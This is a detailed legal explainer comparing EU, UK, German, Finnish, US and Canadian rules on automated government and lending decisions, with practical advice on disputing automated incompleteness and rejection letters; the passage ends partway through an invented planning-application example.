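In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The new version would have listed the situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also have relaxed the contract exception by letting an organisation call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision.

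The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, began revising the proposal in early 2026. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, welcomed the result. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) lists the change to Article 22 among those the Council seemed to have removed, and *The Digital Omnibus*, also by EDRi, describes it as no longer present.

Part of the idea was restored, or was never fully dropped. A revised text in May restated the right not to be subject to automated processing, with exceptions, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. The draft of 22 June, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), appears to keep that wording and add the Commission's point about contracts, that an organisation is not barred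 from automating a decision just because a person could make it. This point is in a recital, an introductory paragraph that guides how courts read a law but does not create a rule by itself.

Governments had planned to adopt the June draft, but the Council took it off the agenda after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to the Czech industry association AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*. The Council agreed a position on 21 October and announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Neither the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* nor The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* mentions Article 22 in its summary of the GDPR changes. This suggests the Council has not made a major change to the article, but a short summary could easily omit a reworded recital.

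*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February and that negotiations with the Council can start only then. The existing Article 22 applies in the meantime.

Even the Commission's version would have made little difference to the pension claim. It would have relaxed the exception for contracts, which would have mostly benefited banks, insurers and phone companies. A public agency would still have needed legislation to authorise automatic rejections.

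### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Under Article 26(11), an organisation that uses certain high-risk systems to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must tell those people that it is doing so. Article 86 lets a person ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

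Both articles also cover decisions in which a person took part. If an official had signed the pension refusal after reading a system's recommendation, Article 22 of the GDPR might not apply, but the AI Act still could. An immigration office that used AI as Canada's did in Kémy Adé's case could not avoid these duties merely by showing that an officer made the final decision.

The covered uses are in Annex III of the Act. Among applications, they include:

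- public benefits and essential public services, where the system assesses whether someone is eligible;
- visas, residence permits and asylum;
- credit, except for detecting fraud;
- life and health insurance, where the system assesses risk or sets prices;
- admission to education and applications for jobs.

Building permits, patents and company registrations are not on the list, so if an AI system rejects a homeowner's plans, the homeowner has no right to an explanation under Article 86, even if the rejection is an expensive mistake.

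Even in a listed field, the Act exempts systems that perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for an assessment, provided they do not pose a significant risk and do not profile people (use personal data to evaluate things like their finances or behaviour). A completeness check that detects a missing bank statement probably qualifies. The exemption does not cover software that uses the statement to determine that the applicant is too poor for a visa, because that is an assessment of eligibility. An agency that combines both functions in one tool would have trouble claiming the exemption.

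The Act also excludes software that only follows rules written by people. This distinction is odd from an applicant's point of view, because an equivalent law might not cover Brazil's refusals of maternity pay, which seem to result from one badly worded question, but would cover a more accurate system that used machine learning.

An amendment postponed many of these duties. It was adopted on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law. Under the original Act, most of the rules for Annex III systems would have applied from 2 August 2026. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* describes a compromise that moves them to 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI in products listed in Annex I, such as machinery and medical devices, move to 2 August 2028.

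Article 26(11)'s duty to inform people has been postponed. The right to an explanation in Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its original start date arguably still stands. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the article that defines them has been postponed. An applicant who asks for an explanation before December 2027 may be told that no system officially counts as high-risk yet.

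### Britain starts from permission

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. The new articles use almost the same threshold as the EU, a "significant decision" with a legal or similarly significant effect. The three pension letters would therefore be classified the same way as under EU law, and the request for a missing page is just as hard to classify. The two laws differ in what the agency may do once a letter meets the threshold.

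| | EU: Article 22 | UK: Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Significant decisions by software alone | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Generally allowed, with safeguards |
| Sensitive data, such as health records | Needs explicit consent or a law in the substantial public interest | Similar restrictions |
| When a decision is solely automated | The article gives no definition | When there is no meaningful human involvement |
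| Who can adjust the definitions | Legislators and courts | A minister can also do so by regulation |

For ordinary data, a British agency does not need an exception in data protection law to reject a claim automatically, but it still needs the legal power to do so. The Social Security Act 1998, for instance, already lets a computer make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation.

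Article 22C requires the agency to give the applicant information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The agency could meet much of this duty in the rejection letter by giving the reason for the objection and a direct way to reach an official. But the article sets no deadline for the official's answer, so the pension claimant could reach an official and still wait months for her money.

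The British approach lets useful automation start sooner, but people who receive a wrong letter have to start the correction themselves. Under the EU rule, legislators at least have to consider the safeguards for a type of decision before an agency automates it.

### What counts as meaningful involvement?

In the UK, these rules don't apply if an agency can show that a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. Article 22A says that anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. That factor is of little use for judging a completeness check, which looks for documents and may involve no profiling.

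British law leaves most of the details to the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Its guidance on the old Article 22 used the test of whether someone weighs up and interprets the automated result before applying it to the individual. Under the similar European guidelines of 2018, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An official who approves rejections from a list without opening the files would fail both tests.

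In June 2025 the ICO said it would consult on updated guidance and later prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. An agency designing a review process should check whether the guidance it is using is final, because the ICO can still change a consultation draft. Even final guidance does not bind the courts, though a court is likely to take it seriously.

Article 22D lets ministers settle doubtful cases more directly, by making regulations on whether a particular kind of review counts as meaningful or a particular kind of decision counts as significant. A minister could protect applicants by declaring that a rejection is always significant if it makes an applicant lose their filing date, or could remove the safeguards from all such letters by declaring that these rejections are not significant.

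### Germany: no automation where there is discretion

Some countries have specific rules for automated administrative decisions. In Germany, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An administrative act is a ruling on an individual case with direct legal effect outside the authority.

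A request for a missing page is normally only a procedural step, so section 35a does not restrict it. A refusal and a rejection that closes the claim are both administrative acts, so they can be fully automated only if a legal provision allows it and the rule being applied leaves the authority no choice.

Suppose an application must include a topographic survey. If the law makes this an absolute requirement, the authority has no discretion, and a program could reject an application that lacks the survey. If an official may waive the survey, as in Seattle's basement case, the authority has discretion, and a fully automatic rejection would be unlawful under a rule like Germany's. Such a rule protects steps like the official's conversation with the geotechnical team.

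Section 35a protects less than it first appears to, though. A margin of assessment exists only where the courts accept the authority's own judgement within limits, as with exam marks. Many vague terms leave no such margin, because courts review them in full and assume there is one correct answer. If a law requires "adequate" documents, for example, Section 35a may not prevent automation, even though deciding what is adequate takes judgement.

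Section 24 of the same act requires an authority that issues decisions automatically to take into account any facts an applicant provides that matter to the case and that the automatic process would not pick up. Software can't do this if its form has only tick boxes. German tax law solves the problem with a field in the tax return where taxpayers can enter anything they think an official should look at. A similar field on a permit application would let an owner write that the work is confined to an existing basement before any system rejected the application.

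The act mainly governs federal authorities. Germany's states, which handle building permits, have their own procedure acts, and areas such as social benefits and tax have separate provisions on automation. An applicant has to find out which rules apply.

### Finland: written rules and a free review

Finland added a chapter on automatic decisions to its Administrative Procedure Act in 2023. An authority may automate a decision only if the matter needs no case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already dealt with the part that does. Officials must write the decision rules in advance, based on the applicable law, which effectively prevents an authority from leaving the outcome to a model that learned its criteria from past cases.

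The chapter mainly covers decisions that conclude a matter, so an automatic request for a missing page is again easier to justify than a rejection. Finland allows automatic refusals, but a person who receives an unfavourable automatic decision must be able to request a free review, which an official has to decide. The decision must also state that it was made automatically, because the person could not otherwise know this from a well-written letter.

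Free review also means that disputing an unfounded objection can't cost more in fees than accepting it, which could happen in the Australian Capital Territory.

A separate Finnish law on information management requires an authority to make a formal decision before it starts using an automatic procedure, and to publish that decision. Outsiders can therefore read exactly which notices Finland's company registry processes without an official, whereas researchers in Brazil were denied the details they requested. The registry goes further than the law requires by sending every likely refusal to a person.

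## What do the United States and Canada require?

The United States has no general counterpart to the EU's limit on solely automated decisions. Someone who gets an automatic letter from an American public body relies mainly on the Constitution, which forbids governments from taking a person's property without due process. That requirement doesn't bind private lenders, but federal credit law has a rule specifically for deficiency letters. Canada regulates federal systems through a government directive, and its courts review the reasons for each decision.

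### A hearing before the money stops

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that New York City had to offer welfare recipients a hearing before ending their payments, because someone with no other income might have nothing to live on during the dispute. The city had let recipients object in writing beforehand, but they could not appear in person until the payments had stopped. The Court found written objections inadequate because many recipients wrote poorly and could not tell which points mattered to the official. An upload box on a benefits portal has much the same weakness.

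The Court took a narrower view in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits after a review of his condition, and argued that he too should have had a hearing first. The Court disagreed, reasoning that disability benefits don't depend on poverty and that officials can assess medical reports on paper. Eldridge could have a full hearing later and would get back pay if he won.

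To decide how much process a person is due, courts now weigh the three Mathews factors:

1. The private interest at stake.
2. The risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of it, and the probable value of additional safeguards.
3. The government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

The second factor depends on an error rate, and the two sides in Mathews disagreed about how to measure it. Claimants won 58.6 percent of the cases they took to a hearing after reconsideration, but the overall reversal rate was only 3.3 percent. An agency defending its automatic letters would prefer the overall rate, but that rate can be low simply because few people appeal, as in Michigan.

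### Mathews and an automatic letter

Suppose a state benefit is worth $700 a month, and a program closes a man's application because it can't find the proof of address he uploaded. He applies again and his payments start two months late, so the mistake costs him $1,400. If 5 percent of such closures are mistakes, and an official who checked each file before closure would catch half of them, each check would prevent an average loss of $35. At $60 an hour, $35 pays for 35 minutes of the official's time, and finding an uploaded document takes far less.

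Courts don't do this arithmetic, and hardship counts for more than the dollar amount suggests. But the example shows why the test could favor a brief human review before closure without requiring an oral hearing. A reviewer can check whether the proof of address is in the file without hearing from witnesses.

The test applies only if the man has a property interest in the benefit, which is less certain for an applicant than for someone already receiving payments. In *Lyng v. Payne* (1986), the Supreme Court noted that it had never held that applicants have such an interest. Some lower courts have held that applicants do have one if the law guarantees the benefit to everyone who meets the criteria. A federal appeals court in New York held this for heating assistance in *Kapps v. Wing* (2005), and another did for veterans' disability benefits in *Cushman v. Shinseki* (2009). The claim is much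 weaker if officials may choose among qualified applicants, as they often can with grants.

The distinction is hard to justify from the applicant's side. A mistake that delays a first payment by two months costs the applicant as much as a two-month interruption costs a current recipient, and the applicant may have less to live on.

Due process also requires a serious attempt to reach the person. In *Jones v. Flowers* (2006), Arkansas had sold a man's house for unpaid taxes after its certified letters to him came back unclaimed. The Supreme Court held that the state should have taken further reasonable steps once it knew he had not received them. A program that closes a file after its letter is returned undelivered is open to the same objection, at least if the applicant has a property interest. The Due Process Clause also protects companies' property, so a developer could use it where the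 GDPR would not help.

### Does automation defeat notice and hearing?

In these cases, the courts assumed that the agency could explain its decision and that someone would question it at a hearing. The law professor Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automation undermines both assumptions.

She first argues that programmers can accidentally change a policy when they turn it into code, and that the altered rule then takes effect without public consultation. In Colorado, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into a public benefits system between 2004 and 2007. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits that the law did not authorize.

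If the system keeps no record of the rules it applied, the agency can't give adequate notice because it doesn't know the reason for the decision. A hearing may not help, since hearing officers tend to trust the computer. Citron also criticized the Mathews test for weighing safeguards one case at a time. Finding a bug might cost $50,000, which no single claim for $1,400 could justify, but the same bug may affect thousands of claims.

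She proposed that systems keep audit trails, that agencies test their software and publish the code, and that hearing officers explain in detail how far they relied on the computer's result.

Her point about notice applies less to a simple completeness check than to a complicated eligibility formula. "We did not receive your proof of address" is a clear reason, and the applicant can disprove it with an upload receipt. Her point about bugs applies to both. If the program fails to recognize one county's new tax bills as proof of address, applicants who submit them may win their disputes one by one while the program keeps rejecting others.

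Courts have sometimes reviewed the method used to make decisions, beyond the individual case. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal court in Idaho held that the state's formula for setting disability care budgets was so unreliable that it violated due process. However, the claimants were already in the programme and brought a class action, which few people would do over a missing document.

### What the White House asks of federal agencies

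Some of Citron's proposals resemble current federal policy. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. OMB defines this as AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The definition covers effects on companies as well as individuals, and it can apply even if an official makes the final decision.

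The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact if an agency uses it as a principal basis for deciding requests for critical federal services and benefits, including loans. An agency that relies on such a system must:

- test it before use, in a way that reflects real conditions, and monitor it afterwards with periodic human review;
- write an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review;
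- train the people who operate it and provide suitable human oversight;
- give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate", without unnecessary burdens;
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

If the agency can't see a vendor's code, it still has to test the system, for example by submitting sample cases and checking the results. To test a completeness check, it could submit 200 old applications whose defects it already knows.

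Agencies had a year to document that they had put these practices in place, and must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify the waiver each year, and the agency must publish a summary of it. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt from the minimum practices if the officer approves them, although the agency should still follow the practices where it can.

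The definition of AI leaves a larger gap, because it excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. In the Rural Utilities Service's broadband loan check, the memorandum would probably cover a model that judged whether a network diagram was good enough to analyze, but not a script that rejected every application with fewer than eighteen attachments. MiDAS used hand-written logic trees, so it would have been outside the definition even if a federal agency had run it. The memorandum does not apply to state or city agencies.

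OMB left M-25-21 in place when it issued separate guidance on language models in December 2025. It can withdraw the memorandum without Congress's approval, as it did with the Biden administration's version in 2025. An OMB memorandum is also an instruction to agencies, so an applicant who never got a human review generally can't sue to enforce it.

### The notice of incompleteness in credit law

Regulation B is more specific, and applicants can enforce it in court. It implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending and requires lenders to explain refusals. The regulation's definition of a creditor can include a government agency, so being public does not exempt a lender.

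When an application lacks something the applicant could supply, 12 CFR 1002.9(c) gives the lender two options within 30 days of receiving the application. It can send a notice of incompleteness, which keeps the application open, or decide on the application as it stands and, if it refuses, send an adverse action notice.

| | Notice of incompleteness | Adverse action notice |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the application | Open | Refused |
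| Main contents | The information needed, a deadline, and a warning that the lender will otherwise stop considering the application | The specific principal reasons, or notice of the right to ask for them |
| Chance to correct | Yes, within a reasonable time | None required |
| If the applicant does nothing | The lender owes no further notice | The refusal stands |

The regulation includes a model notice of incompleteness, Form C-6, which was still in CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 1002* in August 2026. The form has spaces for the missing information and the deadline. A system can fill in both, and the rule does not require a person to look at the result.

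Regulation B doesn't define a reasonable time to reply. Lenders Compliance Group (2013), a consultancy, found no guidance when a lender asked about extending its deadline from 30 to 60 days. A sensible deadline depends on the document. An applicant can find a recent payslip in a day, but a corrected tax transcript could take weeks, so giving every applicant ten days is likely to be unreasonable for some.

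A lender has to make some effort to obtain missing information before holding the applicant responsible for it. NAFCU, a credit union association, describes a duty of due diligence that includes contacting third parties for the information. A letter telling the applicant to supply an appraisal would be hard to defend if the lender's own contractor had not delivered it.

A lender may give incompleteness as its reason for refusing an application only if the applicant could provide the missing information and the lender had too little data to decide without it. This limit comes from *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation. Without it, a lender could conceal its real reason for any refusal by citing an unsigned form. If the lender had enough data and refused because of the applicant's debts, it has to say so,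 even if a payslip was also missing.

The commentary also suggests that an unfounded objection shouldn't extend the lender's deadline. An application is complete once the lender has everything it normally considers, and the lender then has 30 days to announce its decision. Suppose an applicant files every document on 1 March, and on 5 March a program that can't read one payslip sends a notice of incompleteness. The 30 days should still run from 1 March, so the lender would be late on 1 April unless it had noticed the mistake in time.

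The lender might still have a defense. Regulation B excuses a late or missing notice caused by an unintentional mechanical, electronic or clerical error, if the lender can show that it had procedures reasonably adapted to avoid such errors. The lender must also correct the error as soon as possible after discovering it. A lender that regularly checks a sample of its automatic letters is in a much better position to use this defense than one that has never checked them.

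Compliance Cohort's *ECOA Incomplete Application Notice* advises lenders that they can treat an incomplete application as withdrawn, without sending a denial, if the applicant does not respond to a notice of incompleteness. An applicant who replies late may have to start again. If nothing was actually missing, the application was already complete and the lender still owes a decision, but an applicant who never saw the notice may not know to ask for one. Regulation B doesn't guarantee applicants time to supply missing information, because a lender that can't decide without it can deny the application outright.

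### How specific must the reasons be?

An adverse action notice must state the principal reasons for the refusal, and those reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered. If the lender used a scoring system to refuse the application, the reasons must come from the factors scored, and telling the applicant that the score was too low isn't enough. If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggered an automatic denial, the lender must name it.

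US lenders don't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. The CFPB accepts "length of residence" as a reason, even if the lender doesn't say that the residence was too short. The applicant then has to guess what length the lender had on record and how long would have been enough. The EU's highest court required a fuller explanation in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB issued two circulars stating that a lender using AI must give accurate, specific reasons like any other lender, even if its model is too complicated to understand. The agency later rescinded both in a mass withdrawal of guidance. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), which represents low-income consumers, points out that the withdrawal was not based on the circulars' merits, and that the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, which remain.

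That reading seems right. A circular only explains an existing duty, and CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* retains its section on notifications in the edition in force since 21 July 2026. But applicants have lost a clear statement that the regulator would reject the excuse that a system is too complicated to explain, and they may now have to persuade a judge to reject it.

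American credit law also lacks a general right to have a person reconsider a refusal. The National Consumer Law Center wants Congress to create a right to dispute adverse decisions that use AI. It also wants applicants in other fields, such as rental housing, to get specific reasons for refusals. A landlord who refuses an applicant because of a consumer report must name the company that supplied the report, but not the item in it that caused the refusal.

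### California and Colorado

Two states have gone further, though their rules mainly cover decisions by businesses. California's privacy agency adopted rules in September 2025 for technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. They apply to significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

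Consumers will be able to ask how the technology reached its result and, in general, to opt out of its use. A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Many businesses will probably prefer the appeal, because it lets them automate every application and involve staff only when someone objects.

The rules don't cover public bodies, so they don't apply to a city's permit letters or a state's benefit refusals. They also exclude much of the information in bank loan applications, which falls under a federal financial privacy law. They do cover, for example, a rental application to a large property company.

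Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, offers more to someone who has been refused. If a high-risk system is a substantial factor in an adverse decision about, for example, lending, insurance, housing or essential government services, the person must receive the principal reasons and a chance to correct wrong personal data. They can also appeal, with human review if technically feasible. But the Act excludes systems that perform a narrow procedural task, so, like the EU's AI Act, it might exempt a check for missing attachments.

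Stapleton and Bomberger (2026), in *Developments in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Financial Services*, report that the legislature moved the Act's start date from February to 30 June 2026, although state and federal officials had asked for a delay until January 2027. They add that banks are exempt from a number of provisions if they already follow equivalent or stricter rules. Because there is so much pressure to revise the Act, applicants should check the current text before relying on its appeal right.

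### Canada grades the system first

Canada's federal rules apply before any letter goes out. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must assess the impact of an automated system and publish the result before using it. The assessment puts the system in one of four levels:

| Level | Impact | Typical effects | Can software decide alone? |
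|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | Yes |
| II | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term | Yes |
| III | High | Ongoing and difficult to reverse | No |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | No |

The Directive requires a human to make the final decision only at Level III and above, so it doesn't ban automatic refusals across the government. The immigration department's promise that its tools never refuse anyone goes beyond what the Directive would require for a Level II system.

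Departments calculate the level with a questionnaire. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 77. A Level III system has between 51 and 75 percent of the risk points. If the department earns at least 80 percent of the points for these measures, it can deduct 15 percent from its risk score.

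That deduction can remove the requirement for a human decision. A system with 90 risk points scores 53 percent, which is Level III. The deduction lowers it to 76.5 points, or 45 percent, which is Level II, where software may decide alone. This is defensible if the measures make errors less common. But a consultation or a privacy assessment also counts toward the deduction, and neither replaces an official who notices that a survey is unnecessary.

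Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for protective measures, since an unknown measure earns no points, but it also means that a department can end up with a lower impact level because it knows less about its system's risks.

### Reasons, recourse and quality checks

The Directive requires more explanation at higher impact levels. At the lowest level, a department can publish a general explanation of common results. At higher levels, it must give the applicant a meaningful, plain-language explanation with any decision that denies a benefit or service. The department must also tell applicants about any recourse available to challenge the decision, though the Directive does not create a new appeal.

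Departments must test the data and the model for bias before launch, check that the data is accurate and up to date, and monitor results on a schedule. At Level II and above, outside experts must review the system, and the department must publish their review or a summary. If a vendor owns the software, the government must keep the right to test it and to let third parties audit it.

The Government of Canada amended the Directive on 24 June 2025. Its *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger testing, monitoring and senior-level accountability among the changes. The questionnaire page, dated May 2026, still ties the extent of human involvement to the impact level and lists recourse and monitoring as duties at every level.

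### Is a completeness check covered?

The Directive covers fixed rules as well as AI, unlike M-25-21 and the EU's AI Act, but only where a system replaces or assists human judgement. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* excludes clerical tasks, such as checking that all mandatory fields are filled in before a form moves to the next step. The Directive does cover a program that reviews benefit applications and recommends approval or denial.

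An automatic rejection for incompleteness falls between these examples. Checking for a blank field is clerical, but the form in the guide's example moves on after the check, while a rejection closes the application, which can affect the applicant's rights. Deciding whether a document is adequate or whether the requirement applies also takes judgement. A department that wanted to avoid the Directive could describe the whole process as a field check. That argument would be weak if the program rejected a survey for being unclear, but fairly strong if it only refused to accept a form without a date of birth.

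The guide is clearer about summaries, and says its scope includes generating a summary of client information for officers who determine eligibility. This makes it hard to defend the immigration department's view, important in Kémy Adé's case, that such summaries are not part of the decision.

The Directive also covers pilots if their results affect real applicants. It binds only federal departments, so it does not apply to Toronto's building permits or to a private bank. It also excludes the federal tax agency. A department that breaks the Directive faces internal consequences, but an applicant normally has to go to court to challenge the decision itself.

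### Vavilov and the reasons for a refusal

Canadian courts usually ask whether an official's decision was reasonable, a standard the Supreme Court of Canada set out in *Vavilov* (2019). In that case, an official had cancelled the citizenship certificate of a man born in Toronto to Russian spies. The Court held that a decision must be justified, transparent and intelligible in light of the facts and the law. The official must respond to the person's central arguments and give fuller reasons when the consequences are serious.

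Applicants have used this standard to challenge refusals that immigration officers prepared with Chinook, the immigration department's Excel-based processing tool. Karas and Asadi trace these cases through the Federal Court, where applicants who object only to the tool lose. In *Haghshenas* (2023), a man argued that the department had used AI to refuse his work permit. The court found that an officer had made the decision, and held that the use of AI would not determine whether the decision was reasonable. In *Raja* (2023), another applicant argued that Chinook let officers write notes too quickly for a fair assessment, but he had no evidence that Chinook had caused the officer to overlook anything.

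Applicants do better when they challenge the officer's reasons. In *Safarian* (2023), the officer's notes were mostly standard phrases that appeared to come from Chinook. The court accepted that officers may use them, but it set the refusal aside because the reasoning was illogical. In *Khosravi* (2023), the applicant won without proving that the tool was to blame, because the officer had not dealt with her explanation, given in some detail, of her study plan and change of career.

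The court took the same approach in *Mehrara* (2024). The officer doubted that a study programme made sense for the applicant's career, despite detailed evidence about her education, work and business plans. The court set the refusal aside because the officer had not explained why he or she preferred that conclusion to the evidence. It did not find a sufficient link between Chinook and the error.

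This approach is practical for applicants, who can compare a letter with their own documents but can't inspect the department's software. But if the court never has to decide what the tool did, a fault that produces hundreds of bad refusals can remain after one applicant wins. *Raja* requires applicants who blame the tool to show how it affected their case, and the only evidence may be material the department has deleted. In *Mehrara*, the court cautioned that systematically deleting material generated by processing tools may not be best practice, especially when it includes risk indicators.

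### One rejected application

Suppose a woman applies online for a loan to repair her roof and uploads two bank statements, as the lender requires. A program recognizes only one of them. That night, without any human involvement, it closes her application as incomplete and gives her no time to correct the problem.

If the lender is an American bank, Regulation B gives her a good argument. Her application included both statements, so it was complete, and "incomplete" was not a true reason for refusing it. The bank owed her a decision within 30 days, with specific reasons if it refused. If she had left out the second statement and the bank couldn't decide without it, the bank could have closed the file without giving her a chance to supply it.

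If the lender is a US federal agency, the applicant can still try Regulation B. M-25-21 adds a human review only if a learned model processed the statements, not if a fixed rule counted the attachments. Her due process claim is doubtful because officials can often turn down qualified borrowers, so she may have no property interest in the loan. The claim would be stronger if the same program had stopped a benefit she was already receiving.

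A Canadian federal department would first have had to decide whether the Directive covered its program. If the program judged whether each document was a valid bank statement, the Directive probably covered it, and the department should have assessed the program's impact and explained the rejection to her. At Level I or II, the department could still have sent the letter without a person reading it.

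She wouldn't need to know how the program worked to challenge the rejection in the Federal Court, because the letter's reason, one missing statement, is contradicted by the two statements in the file. The court would normally send the application back for a new decision, so she would still have no money for the roof. The lawsuit would also be slow and expensive, while an official could correct the mistake in two minutes.

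## How can an applicant answer and dispute a letter?

The applicant for the roof loan needs an official to look at her file for two minutes. A clear reply sent before the deadline is usually the easiest way to get that. The reply should let someone who has never seen the application check each point quickly.

### Find the deadline first

Before deciding whether the letter is right, the applicant should find out when a reply is due and what happens if none arrives. The letter may give the deadline but not the consequence, which may be stated only in a regulation or on a web page. East Cambridgeshire District Council's *Why Applications are invalid* warns that the council returns an incomplete planning application if the missing items don't arrive within 21 days, and keeps £29 of a householder's fee. Runnymede Borough Council's *Why has my application been made invalid?* gives no such deadline,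 but the council takes no further action until the information arrives, so an applicant who misses the letter could wait indefinitely.

The applicant should also check how the agency counts the days. The period may start on the date on the letter or the date of delivery, and the reply may have to arrive by the last day or only be posted by then. If the rule is unclear, it is safest to assume the earliest possible deadline.

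Sometimes a particular person has to answer the letter. In California's cannabis licensing system, each business owner who receives a deficiency notice must log in and respond through their own account, according to the California Department of Cannabis Control's *Deficiencies*. If a manager answers for everyone, some notices may stay open.

### Sort the objections into four kinds

A letter with five objections may be right about two of them. Each objection needs its own answer, which depends on what went wrong:

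| What went wrong | Example | What to send |
|---|---|---|
| The item is missing | The applicant forgot a bank statement | The statement |
| The item is there, but the check did not find it | The statement is page 7 of a file called "scan3" | The page again as a separate file, and its original location |
| The requirement does not apply | The letter demands a land survey for work inside a basement | The reason, and any exemption or waiver |
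| The agency misread the rule | The letter demands three years of accounts, but the rule asks for two | The text of the rule, and the location of the two years of accounts |

The applicant has to persuade the official to drop the survey, since doing so may require discretion. Accepting two years of accounts when the rule requires two takes no discretion, so there the applicant only has to quote the rule.

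Applicants should be careful about claiming that a supposedly missing item was in the application all along. Li Rong applied for permanent residence in Canada through a programme for farm and food workers. He left his wife's son off the main application form but named him on another form about family members. The immigration department, IRCC, returned the application as incomplete in March 2025. In *Li Rong v. The Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2026), a Federal Court of Canada judge upheld the return because the second form did not appear to include everything the regulations required, notably the boy's nationality and immigration status. The judge also held that the officer had no duty to warn Rong and let him correct the form, because the instructions were clear. By then the programme was full, so he could not apply again.

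If an objection is too vague to sort, such as one that only calls a document "incomplete", the applicant should ask at once what is missing. An answer may not come in time, so the reply to the letter should also address every gap the agency could reasonably have meant.

### Write the reply

1. Answer each objection under the number or wording used in the letter, and give a file name and page. An official can check "Drawings.pdf, page 4" in seconds, but "I already sent everything" means a search through the whole file.
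2. Send whatever is cheap to send, even if the objection is unfounded, and say that you dispute it. For example: "I attach the bank statement again. I first uploaded it on 1 March, so my application was complete on that date." Without the second sentence, the agency might treat the date of the reply as the filing date.
3. Ask for a named person to review the reply. European and British law give some applicants a right to human intervention, but anyone can ask. Otherwise the same program may check the new file and repeat its mistake.
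4. If you need more time, ask in writing before the deadline, with a reason and a date. "The surveyor can come on 14 May, so please extend the deadline to 21 May" is easier to grant than a request for "more time". Keep working to the old deadline until the agency confirms the new one.
5. Keep proof of delivery, including the receipt and an exact copy of every file you sent.
6. Request the application as the agency received it, the rule it applied, and any automated output. The output should ideally list the documents that the system searched.

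The proof and method of delivery can decide a case. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2026), an independent office inside the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), warns that people may need repeated calls, letters or visits to prove that they answered a notice on time. It wants the IRS to confirm electronic replies immediately. Loyola University New Orleans' *Tax Court* cites a petition that a court ruled late because a UPS shop had sent it by ordinary US mail instead of the UPS service that the IRS recognises.

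An applicant should request the file separately from the reply, so that neither delays the other. The agency may take a month or more to answer the request, which is often longer than the cure period, but the file is still useful in a later dispute. If it shows that the agency has only the first 12 pages of a 40-page document the applicant uploaded, both sides can stop arguing about whether the applicant included page 30.

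### An invented example: three objections to a house extension

Suppose Ruth Dobson applies to an English council on 3 March for permission to build a single-storey extension behind her house. On 10 March the council's system sends her a letter saying that the application is invalid and that the council will return it in 21 days, on 31 March, unless she supplies three items:

1. a block plan, which shows the building and its boundaries;
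2. a drawing of the rear elevation, the view of the house from the garden;
3. a tree survey.

Dobson finds that she uploaded another plan twice and forgot the block plan. The rear elevation is in her original application. The council's published list asks for a tree survey only when work comes within 10 metres of a tree, and her nearest tree is 18 metres from the extension. A survey would cost her £400. She replies on 12 March:

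> 1. I left out the block plan by mistake. I attach it as "Block plan.pdf".
>
> 2. The rear elevation was on page 4 of "Drawings.pdf" in my original application. I attach the page again as "Rear elevation.pdf".
>
> 3. I dispute the objection about the tree survey and have not sent one. Your list asks for a survey only when work comes within 10 metres of a tree. The nearest tree is 18 metres away, as the block plan shows. A survey is therefore not reasonable for this project, and trees are unlikely to affect your decision.
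>
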